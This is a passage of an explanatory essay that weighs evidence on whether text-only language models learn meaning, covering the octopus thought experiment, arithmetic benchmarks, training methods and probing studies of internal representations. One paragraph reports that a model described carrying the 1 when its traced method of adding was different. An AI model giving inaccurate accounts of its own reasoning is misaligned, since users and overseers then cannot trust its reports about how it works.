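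Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labeled for entailment. The scores separated entailing pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly, and models that were better at predicting text generally did better. But the direction was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Speakers should avoid a sentence that adds nothing to what they have just said, but the models assigned such sentences higher probabilities than others. The predicted direction worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

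This may be because people are more repetitive than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other writing, and found that about 0.2 to 1.9 percent of sentences followed from the five before them. If speakers always avoided redundancy, they estimated, the rate would be at most about 1 in 100,000. Many of the examples repeated a point for emphasis, like a reviewer's complaint that his beer came with a lemon and not an orange. Others summed up or drew a conclusion. Merrill and colleagues also allow that the models' probability estimates might be systematically wrong.

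This is decent evidence that predicting text teaches models something about which sentences follow from which. It also shows that the theory of how that information gets into text was wrong in an important way. The researchers knew which way to read the scores because they could compare them with human labels. A learner with only the probabilities would need another way to find that out.

### Facts and the word "meaning"

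If an octopus had read everything ever written and could tell which sentences follow from which, but couldn't pick out a coconut, Piantadosi and Hill would say that it knew part of what "coconut" means. Bender and Koller would say that it had learned at most a reflection of the word's meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen would add that the octopus's word may refer to coconuts whichever of them is right. They could all agree about what the octopus can and can't do, so they disagree largely about what to call "meaning".

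In "Language Writ Large" (2024), Harnad argues that ChatGPT does not understand, because nothing connects its words directly to what they stand for. But its performance surprises him, and he suggests that a very large body of text may reflect the world in ways that help the model. One of his hunches is that sentences partly resemble what they describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think that some models are grounded, make the same suggestion and give the example of "Veni, vidi, vici", in which the verbs follow the order of the events. Harnad can accept their point about text and still reject their conclusion that some models are grounded.

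How much can be learned about meaning from text is a question of fact. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation of meaning between sentences, as long as any two candidate meanings would change how likely people are to write some text. Meaning does affect what people write, so text must contain some information about it. But the proof gives no method for extracting that information, and it concerns only relations among sentences, so it doesn't show that the octopus could tell which object is the coconut. How many labeled pictures he would need to identify a coconut is also a question of fact.

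The dispute about intentions is harder to classify, because people disagree both about what an intention is and about what goes on inside a model. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick wants to settle it by studying whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. This can work only if people first agree on what that structure is.

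In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. About half agreed, according to van Duijn and colleagues (2026). The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it reflects what the field thought then. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "non-trivial" meant, so two researchers who expected the same things of a text-only model could have given opposite answers.

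## Did the predicted failures occur?

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper made a few claims that could be tested on better models. The clearest came after GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model.

### Sums

GPT-3 was a fair test of this claim because it was the same kind of system as GPT-2, only larger, and OpenAI had trained it solely to predict text. Brown, Mann and colleagues published GPT-3's arithmetic scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. Brown's team generated 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exact answers. Some prompts contained only the question. "Few-shot" prompts also put several solved problems before it, which doesn't change the model's parameters. The table combines the team's addition scores with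 figures from *A survey on GPT-3* (2022).

| Numbers to add | Question only | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 digits | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| 4 digits | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 digits | under 1% | 9.3% |

A few solved addition problems are unlikely to teach anyone to add from scratch, so they probably helped GPT-3 mainly by showing it what kind of text should come next. This fits the objection in *To Dissect an Octopus* that GPT-2 was continuing web pages, where the next words need not be true.

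It seems unlikely that GPT-3 had memorized all the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with either "+" or "plus", and found 17. Their search would have missed sums written in other ways, but a complete list would have to cover about a million pairs of numbers below 1,000. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, the kind of mistake that comes from partly learning a method.

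Memorization probably helped, though. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, GPT-3 was poor at adding large numbers but could add ones that may appear often in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321. Models also did better at arithmetic in general when the numbers were common in text. The survey attributes part of the difficulty with large numbers to the way they are split into tokens, because the model receives a long number in unpredictable pieces. This is a problem with the form of the input, so knowing what numbers are wouldn't remove it.

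Later text-only models are clearer evidence. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. On simple addition, Llama 3 scored 100 percent at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, OLMo 2 scored 99 percent and Gemma 2 scored 98.5 percent. Three of these are smaller than the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which got two-digit sums right only about half the time. The two studies used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the claim that no pure language model can do sums was wrong.

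Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, suggests a reason in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024). He argues that Bender and Koller paid too little attention to a learner's preferences among theories. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of messages, but a learner that favors simple ones can rule most of them out. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who predicted how the planets would move long before they knew why. Favoring simple theories works well for sums, because a short rule for adding explains far more examples than a long list of answers does, and the simplest rule that gets them all right is addition.

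It works less well for coconuts, because the simplest account of how "coconut" behaves in telegraph messages might not single out the object on the beach. Guerzhoy asks his students whether the octopus could connect words to the tides, which the octopus can feel, but he recognizes that this is a kind of cheating. He then asks whether the octopus could instead use mathematical and physical constants that turn up in conversation. This may be how a learner would get from the form of some messages to their subject. Guerzhoy offers it as a question for discussion, and he claims only that we have no clear reason to think the octopus couldn't learn science.

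### The bear and the catapult

It is harder to say whether later models have passed the other tests in the octopus story. Bender and Koller printed GPT-2's advice about the bear but didn't say how good an answer would have to be. The test is also easier for a model trained on the web, which has probably seen a great deal of advice about bears, and perhaps the 2020 paper too, whereas the octopus had seen nothing useful about them. A chatbot that gives sensible advice today might therefore be adapting what park rangers have written, though it would still be a better correspondent for A than the octopus was.

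The coconut catapult was supposed to avoid this problem by being new. Brown and colleagues ran a small experiment with a similar aim. They defined invented words and asked GPT-3 to use each one in a sentence. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a narrator who received one as a gift from an uncle and loved to play it at home. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other" for a while before going out for ice cream.

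Brown and colleagues ran these examples in one sitting and kept every result. They considered GPT-3 at least proficient at using new words in a sentence, though they admitted that "screeghed at each other" was a little awkward. The octopus might have managed this too. He had worked out that some words are more or less interchangeable, and putting "Gigamuru" where "guitar" often goes usually produces a plausible sentence. A, though, asked for suggestions about a catapult, and useful ones depend on how ropes and coconuts behave. GPT-3's sentences show that a word's novelty alone is not much of an obstacle, but they don't show that GPT-3 could have improved the catapult.

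The early part of the story, in which the octopus successfully pretends to be B, came true quickly. Brown and colleagues showed people short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and about 80 people judged each model's work. They correctly identified whether a person or a model wrote an article 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing and 86 percent for a deliberately bad model. Results were the same for articles of about 500 words. Only 12 percent of people correctly judged a GPT-3 article about a split in the United Methodist Church. Bender and Koller expected this sort of success, because a plausible article only has to resemble other articles. Brown and colleagues noted that factual errors could reveal that a model wrote an article, since it had no access to the facts behind the headline.

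In conversation, a judge can ask about anything, so there is more opportunity to catch a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) states its result in its title. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further on human ratings, so the result is little evidence of what a system can learn from text alone. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also questions whether the octopus story should serve as a test of understanding in the way that Turing's proposal does. It considers the definition that a system understands language if it appears to do so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted conversation. Under that definition, a long run of successes would show that a system understands language. Bender and Koller could not accept this definition, because A is such an interrogator and they think her impression that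 the octopus understands her is mistaken.

### Running code

Most modern models don't meet the conditions of Bender and Koller's Java test, because they also train on tutorials and forum posts that show what programs print. A chatbot that correctly predicts a program's output may have learned from those examples.

The sums are relevant here too, because evaluating an expression is a small part of running a program. On problems with one-digit numbers and two operations, such as 6+(4*8), GPT-3 got only 21.3 percent right, even with solved examples in the prompt. It could add two-digit numbers perfectly, so it apparently had trouble combining steps. It might have done better if it had been allowed to write down that 4 times 8 is 32 before answering.

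Newer systems routinely write out intermediate steps and use them to reach an answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) reports that theoretical work has established that this lets transformers solve problems they can't solve in a single step. Many assistants can also send a program to a computer and read the result. They then give the right output because the computer ran the program, so anyone testing whether the model has learned Java has to switch the tool off.

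### What assistants learn from besides text

Most of the impressive results since 2020 come from assistants, whose training includes things that Bender and Koller exempted from their argument. In the usual process, as Kempt and Lavie describe it, the model first learns to predict text, and then developers train it on problems with detailed solutions written by people. The model is still predicting strings, so it isn't obvious that this second stage gives it more than form. But someone has chosen the examples because each solution solves its problem, and Bender and Koller thought that marking how two pieces of text relate might teach some aspects of meaning.

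Next, people rank the model's answers. Developers use the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Bender and Koller had allowed for something very similar, dialogue in which someone marks whether each exchange succeeded. The model can learn something from ratings about how its words affect a reader, which it can't learn from the words alone. But a reader can be pleased with a false answer, as can the raters whom Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on.

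For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the model writes a program to sort a list. The checker runs the program, and training adjusts the model's parameters according to whether the list is sorted. This check resembles the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as partial grounding for Java, except that a computer now runs the code. The results give the model evidence about what programs do, but not about physical objects such as coconuts.

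Developers also train many assistants on pictures with captions, which Bender and Koller explicitly allowed. Tools are a less clear case. A calculator can supply the right answer to a sum without the model learning anything about numbers, but if developers train the model on the results of its tool use, those results can shape its later behavior.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, remain skeptical, and they limit their claims to text-only models. They argue that such a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with Neil Armstrong because that is the likeliest continuation, and that one trained only on astrology would give answers an astrologer would find plausible. In their view, the model can propose explanations but can't test them against reality unless someone adds another system to do so, and they say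 the need for that system proves their point.

This argument is right about a checker attached to a finished model. It is less convincing about checks during training, because they change the model itself. When the sorting program fails, the model becomes less likely to write that program again, even after the checker is gone. The model still can't check a new answer by looking at the world, but it has learned from something besides what people tend to write.

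Kempt and Lavie conclude that "stochastic parrot" was a good description of earlier models but doesn't fit these ones. They agree with Bender that the models lack grounding, which they think makes the reasoning brittle, but they point out that working differently from a human doesn't imply working worse. They also worry that people who think of chatbots as parrots will underestimate what they can do and so be more exposed to the risks. That worry is a reason to be careful with the phrase, but their account of training is more relevant to whether the phrase is accurate.

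The extra training also makes assistants' successes weak evidence against Bender and Koller's 2020 argument. If an assistant solves a problem that the octopus couldn't, the argument may be wrong, or the ratings, pictures and checked answers may have supplied what the octopus lacked. A base model's correct sums are stronger evidence against the argument than even a brilliant proof from an assistant, because the base model has not had this extra training.

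### Good definitions, bad examples

Some evidence since 2020 looks like what the octopus story predicts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. When asked to supply the missing line of a poem in this form, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly identified the word as not rhyming. The researchers call failures like this "potemkins", after the fake villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

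Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why exams work for people. They represent a person's understanding of a concept, such as the haiku, as a function that labels any piece of text as a correct or incorrect use of the concept. People who misunderstand the concept have the wrong function, but they misunderstand it in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct function, because any human misunderstanding would lead to at least one wrong answer. A machine might misunderstand in ways no person does, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong function. If that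 happens, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of the machine's understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for this on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and the models' definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to write its own examples, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models got 40 percent of both the writing and the editing tasks wrong. They misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, which is a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

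They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge what they had written. The average inconsistency score was 0.22, where random guessing would again score 1, so about 11 percent of the judgments disagreed with what the model had been asked to write. GPT-4o did much worse, at 0.64, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, scored only 0.03.

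In another test, a model answered a standard exam question correctly, wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. The models' grades disagreed with the expected ones about 31 percent of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that is consistently wrong will agree with itself. This assumes that every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, but some could come from a vague question or an arithmetic error.

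A more important weakness is that nobody gave people the same tasks. The framework assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and teachers will know of exceptions. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, and some, like the rhyme, are persuasive. They also tried a stricter keystone, requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. This helped only modestly. However, they then counted a model as understanding the concept only if it got ten more questions right, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 35 percent of the time.

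The results are still good evidence that a correct definition from a 2024 or early 2025 model was weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student. They are not strong evidence about text-only learning, because these models were assistants too. If an assistant's further training weakens its successes as evidence against Bender and Koller, it also weakens its failures as evidence for them. A defender can reply that if a system still fails after further training, text alone would hardly have been enough. That is plausible for concepts like the sunk cost fallacy. Rhyme depends on sound, which English spelling represents badly, so models might fail at it simply because they have not heard the words.

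### Changing the wording

Another way to test whether a model relies on form is to change a problem's wording but not its answer. If Maria has three apples and buys two more, she has five whether or not the question mentions the color of her bicycle. *Language Model Behavior* reports that language models were sensitive to slight changes in the wording of mathematical problems, whether or not the changes affected the solution, and that GPT-3 did worse when a problem included irrelevant information.

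This fits Bender and Koller's account well, since the models seem to have responded partly to how the problems looked, but it isn't conclusive. The same survey compares GPT-3's reliance on superficial cues in some reasoning tasks to what people do, and irrelevant details can confuse people in exams too. An effect of wording therefore shows that a system's method is imperfect, but not that the system has no grasp of the problem.

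These results are also old, so one can't assume that today's assistants make GPT-3's mistakes as often as GPT-3 did. The survey covers research up to early 2023 and reports that models scored below 10 percent on competition mathematics. Two years later, people were debating whether chatbots could help with unsolved mathematical problems. Models may have remained sensitive to rewording even after their scores improved, because developers can raise scores by training on problems in the usual format.

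### Keeping the thesis by giving up its predictions

Further training can't explain the correct sums, because the models were text-only. So a defender of the 2020 argument has to either accept that the models learned something about numbers from text or say that adding doesn't require meaning.

The second answer, that the task doesn't require understanding, is reasonable for sums, since Searle's adding machine does them too. Bender and Koller had already allowed for a similar answer about translation. But if defenders give this answer every time a machine succeeds, their thesis no longer predicts any failure. In that case, perhaps the octopus could have given A useful advice on fighting the bear without understanding her.

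Someone who accepts this holds Searle's position. But Searle's argument was meant to hold even if the answers were perfect, whereas Bender and Koller's depends on what a learner can get from text. If a learner could get every right answer from text, it would be strange to keep saying that text contains too little information, unless meaning never affects the answers. Anyone defending Bender and Koller's argument on that basis would need to explain what meaning is.

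A defender can avoid this by naming the tasks that require meaning before anyone has tried them. For example, a defender might predict that text-only models will remain worse than models that also learn from video at things people rarely write down, such as how a rope slips on a wet coconut. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same text, giving one of them video as well, and asking both the same written questions. This claim is weaker than Bender and Koller's because it allows a text-only model to improve, but it could turn out to be false.

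### The 2025 debate

On March 25, 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California on whether language models really understand. Bubeck was lead author on a well-known 2023 paper that claimed GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that language models do not understand, for much the same reasons as in 2020. She said the claim that they do is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

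Bubeck argued that models do understand, but also said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder", which is nearly what the parrots paper had said about the coherence of a model's text. Bender and colleagues meant that readers are under an illusion, while Bubeck meant that people have to judge for themselves by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go. He also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot helped them understand something, rather than whether it understood, though a good textbook would pass that test too. By the end he said that models are both parrot and spark, that understanding is a continuum, and that the balance is shifting.

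Bender and Bubeck partly agreed about benchmarks. Bubeck described rapid progress, from high-school mathematics toward problems that no human can solve alone, but he didn't think benchmark scores show understanding. When the moderator brought up ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that some people treat as a measure of general intelligence, Bender replied that any benchmark is a selection and that there is a "whole wide world" outside it. Even a perfect score wouldn't answer this objection, but the objection applies equally to any test, so it can't be used to predict what these systems will fail at.

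Bender made a more specific demand, that the data needed to check a claim of understanding not be hidden, because a system that turns text into plausible text may only be showing how closely it models its training data. For sums, the training data matters because it may contain the test problems. Brown and colleagues could search GPT-3's training text for their test problems because OpenAI had the text, but outsiders had to take their word for the result. OLMo 2, which scored 99 percent on simple addition, has public training data, so anyone with enough time and storage can run the same search.

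## What have researchers found inside language models?

In 2021, Bender and colleagues claimed that a language model produces text without any model of the world. Tests of output can't settle that claim. Researchers who look inside a network can record every number it computes, but it is hard to work out what those numbers represent.

### Probes and interventions

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a new list of numbers, called activations. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers will mean. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. Suppose we want to know if a model keeps track of whether the oven is on in a recipe. We run the model on thousands of recipes, save its activations after each sentence, and label them "on" or "off". We then train the probe on most of these examples, without changing the language model,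 and test it on the rest.

If the probe does well on new recipes, the activations may contain information about the oven, or they may contain only a record of the words, from which the probe has learned to work out the rest. To guard against the second possibility, researchers try the same probe on an untrained network or use a linear probe, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Even if the activations do contain information about the oven, the model may not use it.

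An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers leave the recipe unchanged but alter the activations until the probe reads "off" instead of "on", then let the model continue. If it now writes an instruction to turn on the oven, its output depends on what the probe found. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows cause and effect. It is most convincing when the researchers can predict exactly how the output will change, since damaging a network at random also changes its output.

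### Othello without a board

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the center, which are full when the game starts. The model was not given the rules or shown a board, and nothing in its input indicated that square C4 is next to B4.

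After the model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It had not simply memorized games. When Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of four possible openings, its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent.

To tell which moves are legal, an Othello player has to know the color of each disc, which may have changed several times during the game. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colors from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of the squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

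The researchers then changed the model's activations until the probe reported that one disc had the opposite color, and compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 for the original predictions. These impossible boards are the best evidence here, because the model can't have learned from past games what usually follows a position that never occurs.

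The linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to label each disc black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, whereas linear probes for black and white never got much above 75 percent. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents the board this way presumably has to learn them only once.

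A linear probe can't do much calculation, so this result makes it less likely that the probe constructed the board itself. It also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc from the model's board, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73 without the intervention.

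The internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about mid-game, the model often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read correctly. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal, a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board in very similar ways.

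These experiments support Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that predicting moves in written records of a game might require learning its rules. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because a list of moves determines the board completely and the training data contains no illegal moves. Messages about coconuts don't determine the state of a beach, and people often write things that aren't true. The amount of data also mattered. The version of Othello-GPT trained on about 110,000 games by expert players chose illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and the probes were wrong about at least 9 percent of the board's squares.

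### Programs for a robot

In their Java test, Bender and Koller ask whether a model that has seen only code could work out what the code does. Jin and Rinard (2023) tried a similar test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid of obstacles and markers. Their version has five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker.

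The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training example was text showing the five grids before and after the program ran, followed by the program. A model with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text one token at a time. The text never showed where the robot was partway through a program.

The trained model was tested on 10,000 new sets of five before-and-after pairs of grids. In 92.4 percent of cases, it wrote a program that worked on all five pairs. About a fifth of the way through training, it had responded to every set with nine commands to pick up a marker. In the third quarter of training, its programs became much more varied, but at most 25 percent of them worked. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the last quarter. So the model learned what Karel programs look like well before it could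 write one to do a given task.

While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the commands on the grids and trained probes on the model's activations to read the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The combined score was 63 percent for a linear probe and 82 percent for the most powerful probe. In the second half of training, these scores rose, closely tracking the share of programs that worked.

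Two of the three probes were more powerful than a linear one, so the activations might have held only a list of the commands, which the probe itself had learned to carry out. To test this, Jin and Rinard invented two other sets of meanings for the same commands. One swapped left and right, and the other scrambled the commands more thoroughly, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They kept the model's activations and trained new probes to follow the robot under each set of meanings. If the activations held only a list of commands, one set of meanings should be as easy for a probe to learn as another.

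The new probes did worse. For the second most powerful of the three probes, the score fell from 79.1 percent with the true meanings to 76.7 percent with left and right swapped and 66.7 percent with the scrambled commands. A small drop for the swap is unsurprising because a mirrored path is easy to work out from the original. The most powerful probe lost only about six points even on the scrambled commands, perhaps because it could compute more of the answer itself.

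In what Jin and Rinard call an intervention, they changed what the probe had to learn without changing the model's activations. The result is good evidence that the activations fit the true meanings better than false ones. It doesn't show that the model uses those meanings to choose its next command. The Othello interventions did show that a model used its representation of the board to choose its next move.

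The researchers also suggest that the model has something like an intention, because the probes could partly predict where the robot would be after commands the model hadn't yet written. I would not put much weight on this.

 

When predicting the robot's state two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3 percent, but someone who knew the current state and guessed that it would not change would score 75.6 percent. One command ahead, the same guess would score 83.9 percent, higher than the probe's 79.2. Even if the model does plan the robot's turns, that is very different from wanting to tell somebody something.

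Jin and Rinard's experiment is closer to Bender and Koller's unit-test case than to their Java test, because every program came with inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might pick up meaning from unit tests if its developer had first equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Jin and Rinard's model learned a good deal by ordinary next-token prediction without being equipped in this way, so the condition was unnecessary, at least for a language with five commands. Whether a model could learn what programs do from code alone remains open.

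### Colors and compass points

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, built an experiment around the problem of the turned compass, whose directions keep the same relations to each other after the turn. They tested GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, all trained only on text. The prompts contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labeled with a direction, so a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". The examples covered only part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the models had to label grids for the missing directions, such as south and west.

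GPT-3's first answer was right 30 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing among the eight directions. The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing. Because GPT-3 might have seen similar grids on the web, Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the directions, so that "north" meant east, and so on. GPT-3 still got 29 percent right. When they assigned the direction words at random, which destroyed the relations between them, its score fell to 8 percent. So GPT-3 was using the relations between the words, and it used the examples to orient them.

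They did the same with 367 named colors, each paired with an RGB code that gives its amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers. The prompt included six basic colors and 57 others from one region, such as shades of red, and the test used colors from elsewhere. GPT-3's first answer was right 23 percent of the time with the true codes, 21 percent with rotated ones and 11 percent with random ones. The scoring counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", so a model could earn some credit by naming the nearest basic color in the prompt. Stricter scoring gave lower numbers but the same pattern. Many wrong answers were close, such as "wine" for dark red.

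*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the result for rotated colors as evidence that GPT-3 had learned a representation of the structure of color space. This inference is reasonable, but Patel and Pavlick tested only what the model wrote and did not examine its activations. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already examined the activations of BERT and two similar models for 122 color terms in otherwise identical sentences. According to Jin and Rinard's summary, the arrangement of the terms matched a standard map of colors based on human perception.

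None of these models has seen red, and an RGB code is just more text. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that much of what people see can't be written down so easily. Still, their experiment somewhat supports the idea that a reader in the Thai library who had worked out how the words relate to each other might need only a few captioned pictures to connect many of the words to things.

### How a model adds

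In 2025, Anthropic's paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does simple sums. Given 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

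The traced method is a real way of adding, though it is neither a lookup of the whole sum nor the school method. The model's description of it was wrong, and probably came from the many explanations of addition in its training text. People can't always say how they do things either, as with the cricketers who catch a ball without being able to solve the equations, but a model's account of how it works is poor evidence of what happens inside it.

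Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found a similar gap by comparing models' explanations with their results. When models chose settings to make compiled programs run better, their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they adjusted the settings for training another system, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. He tested only these two tasks and the margin of error is wide, but the results suggest that a model can succeed at a task without explaining it correctly, or explain it correctly without succeeding.

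### Streets and planets

Several studies by Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin experiments, suggest that, despite the Othello results, a model can predict well without learning how its subject works. In 2024, he and his colleagues trained models on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxi rides. The models nearly always chose legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their routes contained streets that don't exist. The models also did much worse when they had to take detours.

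Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with laws of force and motion that also apply to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated many solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems not in its training data.

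The researchers then trained the model a little further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the model had learned Newton's laws, it should have needed few examples to predict the other forces, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

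Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello with a new test they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when it has little data. They randomly labeled every board position 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few labeled games, and recorded which labels it predicted for the rest. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board. A model that relies on the board when it learns a new task should give such lists the same label, and should often give different boards different labels. Over many rounds with new labels, the model's predictions depended more on which moves were legal next than on the board. It tended to predict the same label for different boards that allowed the same moves.

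This result and the earlier Othello experiments can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The interventions show that the model uses a representation of the board to predict moves, which is what it was trained to do. Vafa and colleagues show that it makes little use of that representation when it has to learn something else. They point out that an ordinary probe may find several patterns in the same activations and can't show which one the model relies on. Interventions help researchers find out, but only for the task being tested.

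A similar reply applies to the orbit model. Someone can predict an orbit by knowing that it is an ellipse, as Kepler did, without any idea of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reserves the term "world model" for something that captures why the planets move as they do. By that standard the orbit model failed, but so did Kepler, who had a very good model of the solar system in the everyday sense. The paper adds that the reason for the model's failure was still unclear, and looks for it in the inductive biases of transformers. If those biases are the cause, a different design might do better with the same data.

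### What internal structure can settle

Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no model of the world because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Othello-GPT's training didn't include that either, yet it learned to represent a board and use that representation, so the argument doesn't hold in general. This doesn't show that a chatbot has a good model of medicine or of Manhattan. The taxi and orbit studies suggest that researchers have to check each subject separately, and that accurate predictions on familiar cases are not enough evidence of a good model. The 2021 paper also denied that models have communicative intent, and none of the experiments gives a reason to think they do.

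The Othello-GPT findings don't affect Searle's argument. He would call the model's internal representation of the board more syntax, because the program changes the numbers by rules that make no reference to boards. The man in the room could do all the model's calculations on paper, and even carry out an intervention by changing a few numbers, without learning that they had anything to do with a game. Searle gave much the same answer when his critics proposed simulating every neuron in a brain.

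Patel and Pavlick's rotated compass experiment supports part of Searle's argument. GPT-3 did as well when north was in the wrong place as when it was in the right place, which fits his point that a pattern of symbols doesn't determine what the symbols are about. Searle concluded that no program could supply the missing meaning. In this experiment, a few labeled examples were enough for GPT-3 to start using the words correctly in a new setting, though Searle would say that the examples were just more symbols.

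## Does a lack of understanding give a reason not to trust an answer?

The experiments inside language models haven't settled whether these systems understand anything. But suppose the skeptics are right, and an assistant that tells a user two medicines are safe to take together has no understanding of medicine. Many people would conclude that the user shouldn't rely on the answer. Their reasoning is:

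1. The assistant does not understand its answer.
2. Therefore, the user should not rely on the answer.

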